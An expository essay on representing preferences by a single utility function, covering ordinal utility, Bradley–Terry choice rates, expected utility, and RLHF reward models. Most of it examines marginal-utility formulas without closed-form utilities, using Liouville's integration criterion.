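# Representing preferences by a single scalar function: marginal utility, risk and learned reward models

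## What it means for one number to represent preferences

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome in a set, with higher numbers for the outcomes that a decision maker prefers. It is a scalar function because it assigns each outcome a single real number. Economists use utility functions to describe how people spend, save and buy insurance. Decision theorists use them to work out what a person should choose when she does not know how things will turn out.

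The idea is old. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised readers to consider the probability of a good or an evil as well as its size. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that an extra ducat matters less to a rich man than to a pauper, so utility and money must be different quantities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the subject an axiomatic basis in 1944. More recently, AI developers have adopted the same device, which they call a reward model. They train it on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and it gives each answer a score.

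Researchers in all these fields start with partial facts about preferences and look for a single function that accounts for them. The facts may be a ranking, a table of how often people pick one thing over another, or a marginal utility function, which gives the rate at which utility rises with the amount of a good. Whether a single function can account for the facts depends on what they are and on whether the function must reproduce an order, a set of choice rates or a ranking of gambles.

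### Order

A person's preference, in the technical sense, is the relation "at least as good as" between outcomes, as that person ranks them. Economists usually require this relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the person prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. This rules out having no view, like the electrician in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* who has never given much thought to becoming a singer or an astronaut. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Real numbers have both properties under "at least as large as", so no assignment of numbers to outcomes can match a preference that lacks either one.

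If there are only finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity are also enough to guarantee that a utility function exists, as Bonanno (2015) sets out in a game theory textbook. One such function assigns each outcome the number of outcomes that it is at least as good as. This function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its values matters, so any increasing transformation of it represents the same preferences. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Topaz scores 8 and talc scores 1 because topaz scratches talc, and a geologist who replaced every score H by 5H + 17, or by 36 to the power H, would lose no information.

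When there are infinitely many outcomes, a preference can be complete and transitive and still have no function that represents it. The standard example is the lexicographic preference, which ranks pairs of goods the way a dictionary orders words. For example, someone might compare jobs by safety and look at pay only to break exact ties. If each job is a pair (x, y), where safety x and pay y can be any numbers between 0 and 1, her preference is complete and transitive, but Debreu (1954) showed in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* that no real-valued function represents it.

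Suppose, for contradiction, that a function u represents the preference. For each level of safety x, the job (x, 1) ranks above the job (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and we can choose a fraction between them. A safer job ranks above a less safe one whatever the pay, so both values for a higher x exceed both values for a lower x, and the chosen fractions are all different. That would give every real number between 0 and 1 its own fraction. But one can list all fractions in a sequence, and Cantor proved that one cannot do this with the real numbers between 0 and 1, so no such u exists.

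The lexicographic preference is not continuous. The job (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), but any cut in its safety, however small, reverses the ranking. Debreu also proved that a complete, transitive and continuous preference on an ordinary space of goods has a utility function. Textbook writers have sometimes left out continuity. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, noted that Fama and Miller claimed comparability and transitivity suffice, and that their claim fails even for amounts of a single good.

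### Choice rates

People who face the same pair of options twice do not always choose the same one, and different people choose differently. The data are then rates: 73% of the time, say, A wins over B. To represent rates by scores one needs a link function, an increasing function that turns a difference of scores into a probability of being chosen. The most common choice is the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry model:

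P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores, u(A) − u(B). If p is the probability of choosing A, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and lists sport, psychology and voting among its uses.

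These scores carry far more information than an ordinal utility function. The logistic curve is strictly increasing, so each rate determines the exact difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to every score is the only change that leaves all the rates the same. Statisticians usually fix that constant by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero, as in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026).

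The size of the units depends on the link, though. If one divides every difference by a "temperature" before applying the logistic curve, doubling both the scores and the temperature leaves every choice rate unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes this point about the weights in a learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that finite data determine the best-fitting scores, up to the constant, only if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. An item that has never lost has no finite best-fitting score, because a higher score always fits slightly better.

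Some tables of preference rates cannot be reproduced by any set of scores. Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own rate, but ten scores supply only nine free numbers because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of options. Whether scores exist can also depend on the link function. Suppose B beats C 73.1% of the time, A beats B 88.1% and A beats C 95.3%. Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 3 for C, B and A reproduce all three rates. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the cumulative normal curve as its link, predicts 96.4% for the third rate when fitted to the first two, so no scores reproduce the table under that model. Neither model can represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern because, as Fang and colleagues explain, every model of this family implies strong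 stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates.

### Gambles

The most demanding kind of representation concerns uncertain outcomes. A gamble, or lottery, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. A utility function represents someone's preference over gambles if she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found conditions under which such a function exists. Bonanno's version has four conditions and applies to a finite set of outcomes that are not all equally good.

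- Completeness and transitivity: the person's ranking of all gambles has both properties.
- Monotonicity: between two gambles on the best and the worst outcome, she prefers the one with the higher chance of the best.
- Continuity: for every outcome there is some gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good as that outcome.
- Independence: if she is indifferent between an outcome and some gamble, then putting that gamble in the outcome's place inside a larger gamble leaves the larger gamble exactly as good as before.

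Real people often break these axioms, especially independence, and Bonanno suggests reading them as a standard for rational choice, not a description of behaviour. If they hold, the utility function follows quickly. Continuity implies that, for each outcome, she is indifferent between getting it for certain and some mixture of the best and worst outcomes. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that mixture. Independence lets one replace every outcome in a gamble with its equivalent mixture, which reduces the gamble to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and by monotonicity she prefers the gamble for which it is higher.

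In this construction the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 1, but any two numbers would work as long as the best outcome gets the larger one. Given those two numbers, the preference determines the utility of every other outcome. The function is therefore unique up to a positive linear rescaling, which means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

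Two sets of utilities can rank outcomes in the same order but lead to different choices between gambles. For example, the worst, middle and best of three outcomes might have utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for one person and 0, 2 and 3 for another. An even chance of the worst and the best has an expected utility of 1.5 for both people, so the first takes the gamble over the middle outcome and the second refuses it.

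| Scores (worst, middle, best) | Middle chosen over worst | Best chosen over middle | Middle outcome or even gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 73% | 88% | Gamble |
| 0, 2, 3 | 88% | 73% | Middle |
| 0, 2, 6 | 88% | 98% | Gamble |
| 5, 6, 8 | 73% | 88% | Gamble |

Doubling the first set changes the logistic choice rates and leaves the ranking of gambles alone. Adding 5 changes nothing in any column.

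The table uses one set of scores for both purposes, which the theory does not justify. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013; written around 1960) treats gambles, where chance affects what a person receives, separately from choice rates, where chance affects which option she picks. The scores derived from her choice rates and those derived from her choices among gambles may have only their ranking of the options in common.

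How much this matters depends on what the function is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. Many reward functions may fit even unlimited data, but the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. An order over sure outcomes passes this test if the task is to pick the best available sure outcome, but it fails for a choice among gambles, as the first two rows of the table show.

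### Reward models

Developers of language models use the Bradley–Terry formula because people can say which of two poems is better much more easily than they can write down what makes a poem good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt with two responses and indicate which they prefer, sometimes on a graded scale. Early annotators for Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone then reduces the grades to a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected.

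A neural network r takes in a prompt x and a response y and puts out one number, r(x, y). Training adjusts the network to lower the average of

−log P(chosen over rejected)

with P from the Bradley–Terry formula and r in the place of u. If the chosen response leads by 2 points the penalty is about 0.13; if it trails by 2 the penalty is about 2.13, so the pairs that the network has the wrong way round push hardest on its parameters. The trained reward model can then score responses that no annotator has seen. In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, meaning the language model that writes the responses, so as to raise their average score.

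The classical theory does not fully carry over to reward models because it gives every item its own free score, whereas, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, a single network produces the scores for all prompts and responses. Annotators also compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the fit. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore need not mean that the first response is better. This ambiguity passes the test of Skalse and colleagues, because the constant shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

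Averaging the scores requires a stronger assumption, because it treats them as utilities for gambles, while the comparisons showed only how often people chose one option over another. Lambert says RLHF relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify a scalar reward, but he thinks essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold there, because annotators' preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. He also objects that these preferences have many dimensions. This objection seems weaker, to the extent that it is separate from the others, because a person can care about many things and still rank all gambles consistently.

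### Whether a function exists and whether it has a formula

It is easy to confuse the existence of a utility function with someone's ability to write it down. Bonanno observes that a person may satisfy all the axioms and have no answer to the question "what is your utility function?", perhaps because she has never heard of such a thing. An interviewer could still find it. With m outcomes at most m − 1 questions are enough: one for the ranking, and then one for each outcome in between, asking what chance of the best outcome against the worst would be just as good. If her answer for some outcome is 0.4, its utility is 0.4. The finished function is a list of numbers with no formula behind it. (Whether she "really has" this function or merely chooses as if she did is a matter on which philosophers disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The theorem does not settle it.)

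A closed form is a formula built from finitely many elementary functions, such as powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. Many well-defined functions have no closed form. For example, the cumulative normal curve in the Thurstone–Mosteller model has none, but statisticians can compute its values to any precision. A reward model is also a well-defined function, though its only formula is the whole network with all its parameters.

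The lexicographic preference is easy to state and to apply to two jobs, but no utility function represents it. Conversely, a utility function may exist even if an economist who integrates marginal utility finds no formula for it, because the integral may not be an elementary function.

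## Risk preferences with a formula for marginal utility but none for utility

Economists usually predict how much insurance a farmer will buy, or how many shares a saver will hold, by starting with a formula for the utility of money and adjusting a few parameters to fit the person's behaviour. Meyer (2007), in *Representing Risk Preferences in Expected Utility Based Decision Models*, proposed starting with a formula for marginal utility instead. He argued that such formulas are easier to find and work just as well in practice. He also claimed that some of them describe preferences "which cannot be represented by any utility function". This claim is true only if "utility function" means a formula of a certain kind.

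### From risk aversion to utility in three steps

Suppose that a person maximises the expected value of u(x), where x is her wealth, and that she always prefers more wealth to less. If her marginal utility u'(x) falls as wealth rises, a loss costs her more utility than an equal gain would add, so she refuses fair bets. How much she dislikes them depends on how fast u' falls relative to its own size. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured this in the 1960s by absolute risk aversion,

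A(x) = −u''(x)/u'(x),

and by relative risk aversion, R(x) = x·A(x). To escape a small fair bet she would pay about half of A(x) times the variance of the bet. If A is 0.25 at her present wealth, for example, she would pay about 0.00125 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 0.1.

Adding a constant to u leaves u' unchanged, and multiplying u by a positive number multiplies u' by the same number. Neither change affects A, so all the utility functions that represent her preference have the same A. A determines everything about the preference except its direction, because u and −u have the same A. Economists settle the direction by assuming that utility increases with wealth.

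Pratt described how to go backwards from A to u:

1. Integrate A(x) and change the sign. The result is ln u'(x), up to a constant.
2. Raise e to that power. This gives u'(x).
3. Integrate u'(x) to get u(x).

If A is a constant α, the three steps give −αx, exp(−αx) and −exp(−αx)/α. Meyer points out that getting a simple formula at every step is unusual. Step 1 often gives an elementary function, because many simple choices of A have an elementary integral, and step 2 then always does. Step 3 usually does not, because the integral of u' is rarely elementary, even when u' is a short formula. An economist who insists on a formula for u therefore has to discard most of the risk preferences for which she could write down A and u'.

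### The usual families

Economists' formulas for utility have become longer and more flexible over time. Arrow and Pratt gave the two simplest families, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). Each has one parameter, which sets how risk-averse a person is but not whether her risk aversion rises or falls with wealth. Robert Merton's 1971 hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA) family can represent either case. So can the expo-power form, which Saha (1993) introduced in *Expo-Power Utility*, partly because a badly chosen formula can bias estimates of how people respond to risk. Saha and two colleagues later fitted it to the choices of Kansas wheat farmers.

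Xie (2000), in *Power Risk Aversion Utility Functions*, proposed another family of utility functions for economic growth theory. Meyer compared its absolute risk aversion with that of the expo-power form and found that the two families are the same with the parameters renamed. Conniffe (2007), in *The Flexible Three Parameter Utility Function*, generalised it again to a form that includes HARA and can allow for a subsistence level of consumption or a point at which a person has had enough.

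| Family | Utility u(x) | Absolute risk aversion A(x) |
|---|---|---|
| CARA | −exp(−αx) | α |
| CRRA | x^(1−β)/(1−β), or ln x if β = 1 | β/x |
| HARA | ((1−γ)/γ)·(βx/(1−γ) + η)^γ | 1/(x/(1−γ) + η/β) |
| Expo-power | θ − exp(−βx^α) | (1 − α + αβx^α)/x |
| Flexible three-parameter | (1/γ)·(1 − B^(1/k)), where B = 1 − kγx^(1−σ)/(1−σ) | σ/x + (1−k)γx^(−σ)/B |

The Greek letters are parameters, and the same letter means different things in different rows. The θ in the expo-power form only shifts utility up or down, so the family effectively has two parameters.

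Meyer complains that the economists who proposed these formulas rarely explained where they came from. His Theorem 1 gives most of them a common source. Take a function h(x) whose integral H(x) is elementary, and suppose that

A(x) = h(x) − h'(x)/h(x).

Then u(x) = −exp(−H(x)) is a utility function with this A. This follows from the three steps: the integral of −A is −H + ln h, its exponential is h·exp(−H), and this is the derivative of −exp(−H). A constant h gives CARA, and h = γx^(−σ) gives Xie's version of the expo-power form.

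Meyer also lists h = β/x as the choice that gives CRRA. This choice gives A(x) = (β + 1)/x, so the person's relative risk aversion is constant at β + 1, not β. With β positive, it is always above 1.

The theorem's condition is close to necessary, although Meyer describes it as sufficient and very restrictive. Any elementary utility function that is bounded above on the range of wealth in question can be turned into a function u that is negative throughout that range by subtracting a constant. Then H = −ln(−u) is elementary, and its derivative h satisfies the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore covers nearly all elementary utilities, but it doesn't make them easier to find, because finding h is as hard as finding u.

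### Meyer's example

Meyer's main example of a preference without a utility formula has

A(x) = α/x^(λ+1) and R(x) = α/x^λ,

where α is positive and sets the overall strength of risk aversion, and λ controls how risk aversion changes with wealth. Absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises if λ is greater than −1, and relative risk aversion falls if λ is greater than 0. Meyer calls these preferences isoelastic because a 1% rise in wealth always changes A by about the same percentage, −(λ + 1), and R by about −λ percent.

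When λ is not zero, the integral of −α/x^(λ+1) is α/(λx^λ), so the first two steps give

u'(x) = exp(α/(λx^λ)).

Setting λ = −1 gives u' = exp(−αx), which is CARA. When λ = 0, the integral in step 1 is a logarithm instead, so u' = x^(−α), which is CRRA.

Meyer builds further examples from the fact that adding two absolute risk aversions multiplies the corresponding marginal utilities. For instance, A(x) = α + β/x combines a CARA part with a CRRA part, and its marginal utility is the product exp(−αx)·x^(−β). Adding a third term, γ/x², gives his three-parameter form:

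A(x) = α + β/x + γ/x², u'(x) = x^(−β)·exp(−αx + γ/x).

He offers this as an alternative to HARA and expo-power. It is easier to read than the flexible three-parameter form in the table, and it contains CARA (β = γ = 0) and CRRA (α = γ = 0) as special cases. But in general it has no elementary integral.

### Why the utility function exists anyway

Every continuous function on an interval has an integral. If u' is positive and continuous for positive x, we can pick a starting point, say 1, and define u(x) as the area under u' between 1 and x, counted as negative when x is below 1. This u is a function that gives each level of wealth one real number. Its derivative is u', its absolute risk aversion is A, and a person with these risk preferences always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u. That is all that representing a preference over gambles requires. (The area can become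 infinite as x approaches 0 or grows without limit, as it does for some of Meyer's functions, but this doesn't matter for gambles whose outcomes lie between two positive amounts.)

In Meyer's example with λ = 1, marginal utility is exp(α/x), and we can even write the integral in a familiar notation:

u(x) = x·exp(α/x) − α·Ei(α/x).

Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function with derivative Ei'(t) = exp(t)/t. Differentiating the first term of the formula gives exp(α/x) − (α/x)·exp(α/x), and differentiating the second gives (α/x)·exp(α/x). The sum is exp(α/x), which confirms the formula.

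So it is wrong to say that no utility function represents these preferences. Meyer also puts it correctly when he writes in his abstract that no "functional form" for utility represents them, and when he explains elsewhere that the integral of u' has no closed form. He seems to treat "no closed-form utility function" as "no utility function" because, for his purpose, a utility function is something an economist can put into an applied model. By contrast, no real-valued function represents the lexicographic preference between jobs, with or without a formula.

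### Liouville's criterion

Meyer asserts without proof that his example has no closed form. To prove it one needs a theorem of Joseph Liouville, which Singer, in *Comments on Rosenlicht's Integration in Finite Terms*, dates to 1835. Conrad, in *Impossibility theorems for elementary integration*, states it as follows. Let f and g be rational functions (ratios of polynomials), with f not zero and g not constant. Then f(x)·exp(g(x)) has an elementary integral if and only if some rational function R satisfies

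R'(x) + g'(x)·R(x) = f(x).

Conrad allows complex numbers in elementary functions, which makes a proof of impossibility stronger.

The derivative of R·exp(g) is (R' + g'R)·exp(g), so if R solves the equation, R·exp(g) is the integral we want. The converse is harder because it requires showing that no other kind of elementary function could be the integral. The idea behind it is older than Liouville. Singer quotes Laplace's remark that differentiation does not remove exponentials, so an integral can contain only the exponentials already in the function being integrated.

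For λ = 1 we have f = 1 and g = α/x, so g' = −α/x² and the equation is

R'(x) − αR(x)/x² = 1.

Suppose a rational function R solves it. We first show that R is a polynomial. If it isn't, its denominator is zero at some real or complex number z, and near z R grows like 1/(x − z)^m for some whole number m ≥ 1. If z is not 0, then R' grows like 1/(x − z)^(m+1), while αR/x² grows only like 1/(x − z)^m and can't cancel it. If z is 0, then αR/x² grows like 1/x^(m+2), which is faster than R'. Either way, the left-hand side is unbounded near z, so it can't equal the right-hand side, which is 1.

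So R is a polynomial. Since αR/x² equals R' − 1, a polynomial, x² must divide R. R can't be zero, because the equation would then be 0 = 1, so its degree n is at least 2. R' has degree n − 1, which is at least 1, and R/x² has degree n − 2. The left-hand side therefore has degree n − 1 and can't equal the constant 1. No rational R solves the equation, so exp(α/x) has no elementary integral.

The same argument works for every positive whole number λ, with x^(λ+1) in place of x². It also works for λ = −2, where marginal utility is the bell curve exp(−αx²/2), Conrad's first example. The utility function is then the cumulative normal curve, up to rescaling.

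Meyer adds that CARA (λ = −1) and CRRA (λ = 0) "appear to be the only two forms" in his isoelastic family with an elementary utility. They are not. Let λ = −1/2, so that absolute risk aversion is α/√x and marginal utility is exp(−2α√x). With t = √x we have dx = 2t dt, and the integral becomes that of 2t·exp(−2αt), which yields to integration by parts. The result is

u(x) = −(1 + 2α√x)·exp(−2α√x)/(2α²).

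This is an ordinary formula for a person whose absolute risk aversion falls and whose relative risk aversion rises with wealth. It also fits Meyer's Theorem 1, with h(x) = 2α²/(1 + 2α√x).

There are infinitely many such cases. Substituting t = x^(−λ) turns the integral of u' into a constant times the integral of t^(a−1)·exp(αt/λ), where a = −1/λ. If a is a positive whole number, repeated integration by parts removes the power of t, so utility is elementary for λ = −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on. Liouville's criterion shows that utility is not elementary for any other rational λ apart from 0. All the exceptions have constant or rising relative risk aversion. Meyer was most interested in relative risk aversion that falls with wealth, which requires a positive λ. He is right that no elementary utility exists in that case, at least for rational λ.

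Whether a utility function has a closed form depends on which functions are allowed in the formula. If only powers of x were allowed, a CRRA decision maker with β = 1 would have no closed-form utility, because the integral of 1/x is ln x, a function economists use all the time. *Integration in terms of exponential integrals and incomplete gamma functions I* (2018) extends Liouville's theory to a longer list of functions, which includes Ei and the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(a−1)·exp(−t). With these functions allowed, Meyer's λ = 1 utility has a closed form.

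Economists have already started to use such lists. Behrens and Murata (2025), in *Linear fractional relative risk aversion*, study preferences with

R(x) = (αx + β)/(ασx + 1)

and write the utilities with Gauss's hypergeometric function, which is an infinite series. Setting σ = 0 gives R(x) = αx + β, which is Meyer's combination of CARA and CRRA. In their application x is the quantity of a good that a consumer buys, and R determines how far firms raise prices above cost. They estimated the parameters from data on firms in eleven sectors. The older families correspond to β = 0 (HARA) and β = 1, and in ten of the eleven sectors the estimate of β differed significantly from both. This supports Meyer's practical complaint. If economists use only the families with convenient utilities, they may exclude the preferences that fit the data best.

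### Choosing between gambles with marginal utility alone

Meyer's other main claim is that an economist who knows u' doesn't need u. Here he is right, and the reason is integration by parts. Consider gambles whose outcomes all lie between a and b, and let F(x) be the probability that a gamble pays x or less. Then

expected utility = u(b) − ∫ u'(x)·F(x) dx,

with the integral running from a to b. The integral measures how far the gamble falls short of getting b for certain. Each small step in wealth is worth u'(x)dx, and F(x) is the chance that the gamble leaves the person without that step. Since u(b) is the same for every gamble, she prefers the gamble with the smaller shortfall, and nobody has to know u to calculate it.

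If α = λ = 1, then u'(x) = exp(1/x). The area under u' is about 2.020 between 1 and 2 and about 1.502 between 2 and 3, a total of 3.522. A computer finds these areas numerically, but even Simpson's rule with only five values of u', at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, comes close, with a total of 3.528.

Suppose one gamble pays 1 or 3 with equal chances. Its F is 0.5 from 1 to 3, so its shortfall is half of 3.522, or 1.761. A second gamble pays 2 with probability 90% and 1 with probability 10%. Its F is 0.1 between 1 and 2, and 1 from 2 onwards, so its shortfall is 0.1 × 2.020 + 1.502 = 1.704. The person prefers the second gamble, although it pays 1.9 on average and the first pays 2.

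The certainty equivalent is the sure amount c that is as good as the gamble. Textbooks find it by applying the inverse of u to the expected utility, but Meyer's version needs no formula for u or its inverse. It requires c to have the same shortfall as the gamble, so the area under u' from c to b must equal the integral of u'·F. For the even chance of 1 or 3, the area under u' from c to 3 must be 1.761, which makes c about 1.846. The person in Meyer's example would therefore give up about 0.154 of the average payoff of 2 to avoid the risk. A person with utility ln x would give up more, since her certainty equivalent is √3, or about 1.73. She is more risk averse because her relative risk aversion is 1 at every level of wealth, while in Meyer's example it is 1/x, which falls from 1 to 1/3 over this range.

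The same areas give the odds she needs to accept a bet. At wealth 2, a stake of 1 puts 2.020 of utility at risk for a possible gain of 1.502, so she accepts if her chance of winning is above 2.020/3.522, or 57.4%. Under Pratt's approximation, which Meyer rederives from u' alone, the chance of winning must exceed the chance of losing by about half the stake times A. Since A(2) is 0.25, the required margin is 12.5 percentage points, which means a 56.25% chance of winning. This estimate is a little too low because the stake is large compared with her wealth.

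When a person chooses an amount rather than one gamble from a list, economists already work with u'. To find the best amount they set the derivative of expected utility to zero, and the resulting equation contains only marginal utilities. Suppose that our decision maker has wealth 2 and can stake any amount s on a bet that she wins with probability 60%, doubling her stake, and otherwise loses. At the best stake,

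0.6·exp(1/(2 + s)) = 0.4·exp(1/(2 − s)).

Taking logarithms turns this into a quadratic equation, so her best stake has a closed form even though her utility function doesn't: s = (√(1 + 4L²) − 1)/L, where L = ln 1.5 is the log-odds of winning. She should stake about 0.71.

### The equity premium

Meyer's isoelastic family has had at least one serious application, to the equity premium puzzle. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott pointed out that shares had historically earned far more than safe assets, and that the standard model of saving and investment could not explain so large a gap with plausible levels of risk aversion. Narayana Kocherlakota showed in 1996 that no constant level of relative risk aversion accounts for both the premium on shares and the low interest rate on safe assets.

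Meyer reports a different result when relative risk aversion falls as consumption rises. With λ raised from 0 to 1 or 2, some values of α make both the historical premium and the historical interest rate consistent with people choosing their consumption and investments optimally. Meyer and Meyer (2005), in *Risk preferences in multi-period consumption models, the equity premium puzzle*, present a utility function of this general kind as an alternative to habit formation, the hypothesis that people's satisfaction from consumption depends on what they are used to.

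I don't expect economists to abandon CRRA on this evidence alone. A model with an extra free parameter will usually fit better, and matching two historical averages is a weak test. Still, the result shows that the choice of formula can matter a great deal. Kocherlakota's conclusion held for a family of preferences that economists use largely because it is simple, and a modest departure from that family overturned it.

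### An earlier family without closed forms

LiCalzi and Sorato (2003), in *The Pearson System of Utility Functions*, had worked with marginal utility four years before Meyer's paper. Meyer cites them only for the idea of borrowing utility formulas from probability theory, but most of the formulas that they list are for u'. They start from a risk aversion function with four parameters,

A(x) = (x − m)/(ax² + bx + c),

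which includes the HARA family. It also includes S-shaped utilities, for people who avoid risk above a reference point m and seek it below. Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, requires utilities of that shape. With a = c = 0 the formula reduces to a constant plus a multiple of 1/x, so Meyer's combination of CARA and CRRA was already in this family.

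LiCalzi and Sorato acknowledge that some of their utility functions have no closed form. They call this "an acceptable shortcoming" because computers can integrate u' numerically, and because expected utility needs only u' after integration by parts. *Rationalizing Investors Choice* (2013), which matches utility functions to probability distributions, also accepts utilities without a closed form. It notes that the utility for the exponential distribution has none, and describes it by its absolute risk aversion, which falls with wealth.

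LiCalzi and Sorato's third and most interesting reason comes from interpreting utility as a probability. If utility u rises from 0 at the lowest level of wealth to 1 at the highest, it has the mathematical properties of a cumulative probability distribution, and marginal utility u' has those of a probability density. Their example is someone saving for retirement whose target is the amount she will need, which she doesn't know exactly. If u(x) is the probability that the target is x or less, and the target is independent of her investment returns, then the expected utility of an investment equals the probability that it will meet the target. She would therefore make the same choices whether she was maximising expected utility or her chance of having enough.

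On this reading, marginal utility is the natural starting point because it shows which targets are more likely than others. If the saver's uncertainty about her target follows a bell curve, her utility function is a cumulative normal curve, which gives the probability that a given amount of savings will be enough.

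## Marginal utility functions with jumps, spikes and flat parts

Meyer's marginal utility functions are continuous and positive at every positive level of wealth, so they have integrals. But a person's marginal utility may drop suddenly at her present wealth because losses matter more to her than gains, grow without limit as she approaches ruin, or fall to zero over some range. Such a function still determines her preference between gambles if its integral is finite and accounts for every change in her utility.

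### When the area is enough

Let m(x) be a proposed marginal utility function for amounts of a single good, such as money. It is locally integrable if the area under it is finite over every closed interval in the range of amounts. Area here means the Lebesgue integral, which is defined for more irregular functions than the integral taught in school. We then define u(x) as the area under m from some starting point to x, just as for Meyer's functions. Moving the starting point only adds a constant to u. This u is continuous, and if m is never negative, u never falls. If all the outcomes lie in some closed interval within the range, every gamble has a finite expected utility, so u ranks them all.

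Changing m at a single point doesn't change u, because a point has no width. Nor does changing m on any set of total length zero, meaning a set we can cover with intervals whose total length is as small as we like. Two functions are equal "almost everywhere" if they differ only on such a set. So two locally integrable functions give the same preference over gambles exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other almost everywhere.

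Flat parts cause no difficulty for marginal utility, but they do for absolute risk aversion. Suppose m is 1 up to 100, 0 between 100 and 200, and 1 again above 200. A person with this marginal utility is indifferent between all amounts from 100 to 200. An even chance of 0 or 300 has an expected utility of 100, the same as the utility of 150, so she is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 150. If m were 5 above 200, the gamble would have an expected utility of 300 and she would take it. In both cases, A(x) = −u''/u' is zero below 100 and above 200, and 0/0 in between. Pratt's derivation of u from A therefore fails here, because A doesn't determine how marginal utility above 200 compares with marginal utility below 100.

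### A kink at present wealth

Now let x be a gain or loss, and let the marginal utility m be 2 for losses and 1 for gains. No utility function u has m as its derivative everywhere, whatever value we give m at zero. If u had a derivative at zero, it would be continuous there, so by the mean value theorem the line from zero to any gain would have slope 1 and the line from any loss to zero would have slope 2. Both slopes would also have to approach u′(0) as the gain and loss shrink, which is impossible because they stay at 1 and 2.

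The area under m still exists, and it gives u(x) = 2x for losses and u(x) = x for gains, a function with a kink at zero. An even chance of winning or losing 100 has an expected utility of (−200 + 100)/2 = −50. Since u(−25) = −50, the certainty equivalent is −25, and the person would pay up to 25 to avoid the gamble.

She would pay a quarter of the stake, however small it was. With a smooth utility function, by contrast, the premium for a small stake is roughly proportional to the square of the stake, by Pratt's approximation. In *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, Segal and Spivak (1996) use a theory more general than expected utility to show that having premiums proportional to small stakes is equivalent to a certain kind of non-differentiability.

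Economists almost always assume that utility is differentiable, but Nielsen (1999), in *Differentiable von Neumann-Morgenstern utility*, pointed out that nobody had translated the assumption into behaviour. He gave two tests for a risk-averse person, each of which is necessary and sufficient:

- As a gamble shrinks, the premium that she would pay to avoid it becomes negligible compared with the average size of the gain or loss.
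- As the stake in a two-outcome bet shrinks, the extra chance of winning that she demands goes to zero.

The person with the kink fails both tests at zero. Her premium stays at a quarter of the stake, and she needs a two-thirds chance of winning before she will bet any amount at even odds. She would therefore stake nothing on the even-odds bet with a 60% chance of winning, on which the decision maker in Meyer's example staked about 0.71. Nakamura (2015), in *Differentiability of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions*, starts from Arrow's observation that someone with a differentiable utility function will always accept a small enough stake in a favourable bet, and bases the conditions for differentiability on the converse.

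### Infinite marginal utility and unbounded utility

Marginal utility can be infinite at a point where utility is finite. If m(x) = 1/√x, the area under m between 0 and x is 2√x, so receiving nothing has a finite utility. But if m(x) = 1/x², the area between x and 1 is 1/x − 1, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The utility function is then u(x) = −1/x, the CRRA form with a relative risk aversion of 2. It still ranks all gambles with finitely many outcomes, all of them positive.

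Zero would need a utility of minus infinity, because any finite number would place it above some small positive amount. Any chance of zero would then outweigh everything else, so the person would prefer a certain penny to a 99.9999999% chance of a million and otherwise nothing. This violates the continuity axiom, which requires some mixture of zero and a million to be exactly as good as a sure 1, because every mixture is worse than a sure 1 unless its chance of zero is nil, when it is better. Expected utility also can't rank a gamble with a 1% chance of zero above one with a 99% chance, because it is minus infinity for both.

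She could still rank all these gambles consistently. For example, she could always prefer the smaller chance of zero and break ties by the expected value of −1/x over the remaining outcomes. This ranking satisfies independence, and *Math appendix for "Why you must maximize expected utility"* works out von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for rankings that need not be continuous. But her ranking is lexicographic, like the ranking of jobs by safety and then pay, so the same argument shows that no real-valued function represents it.

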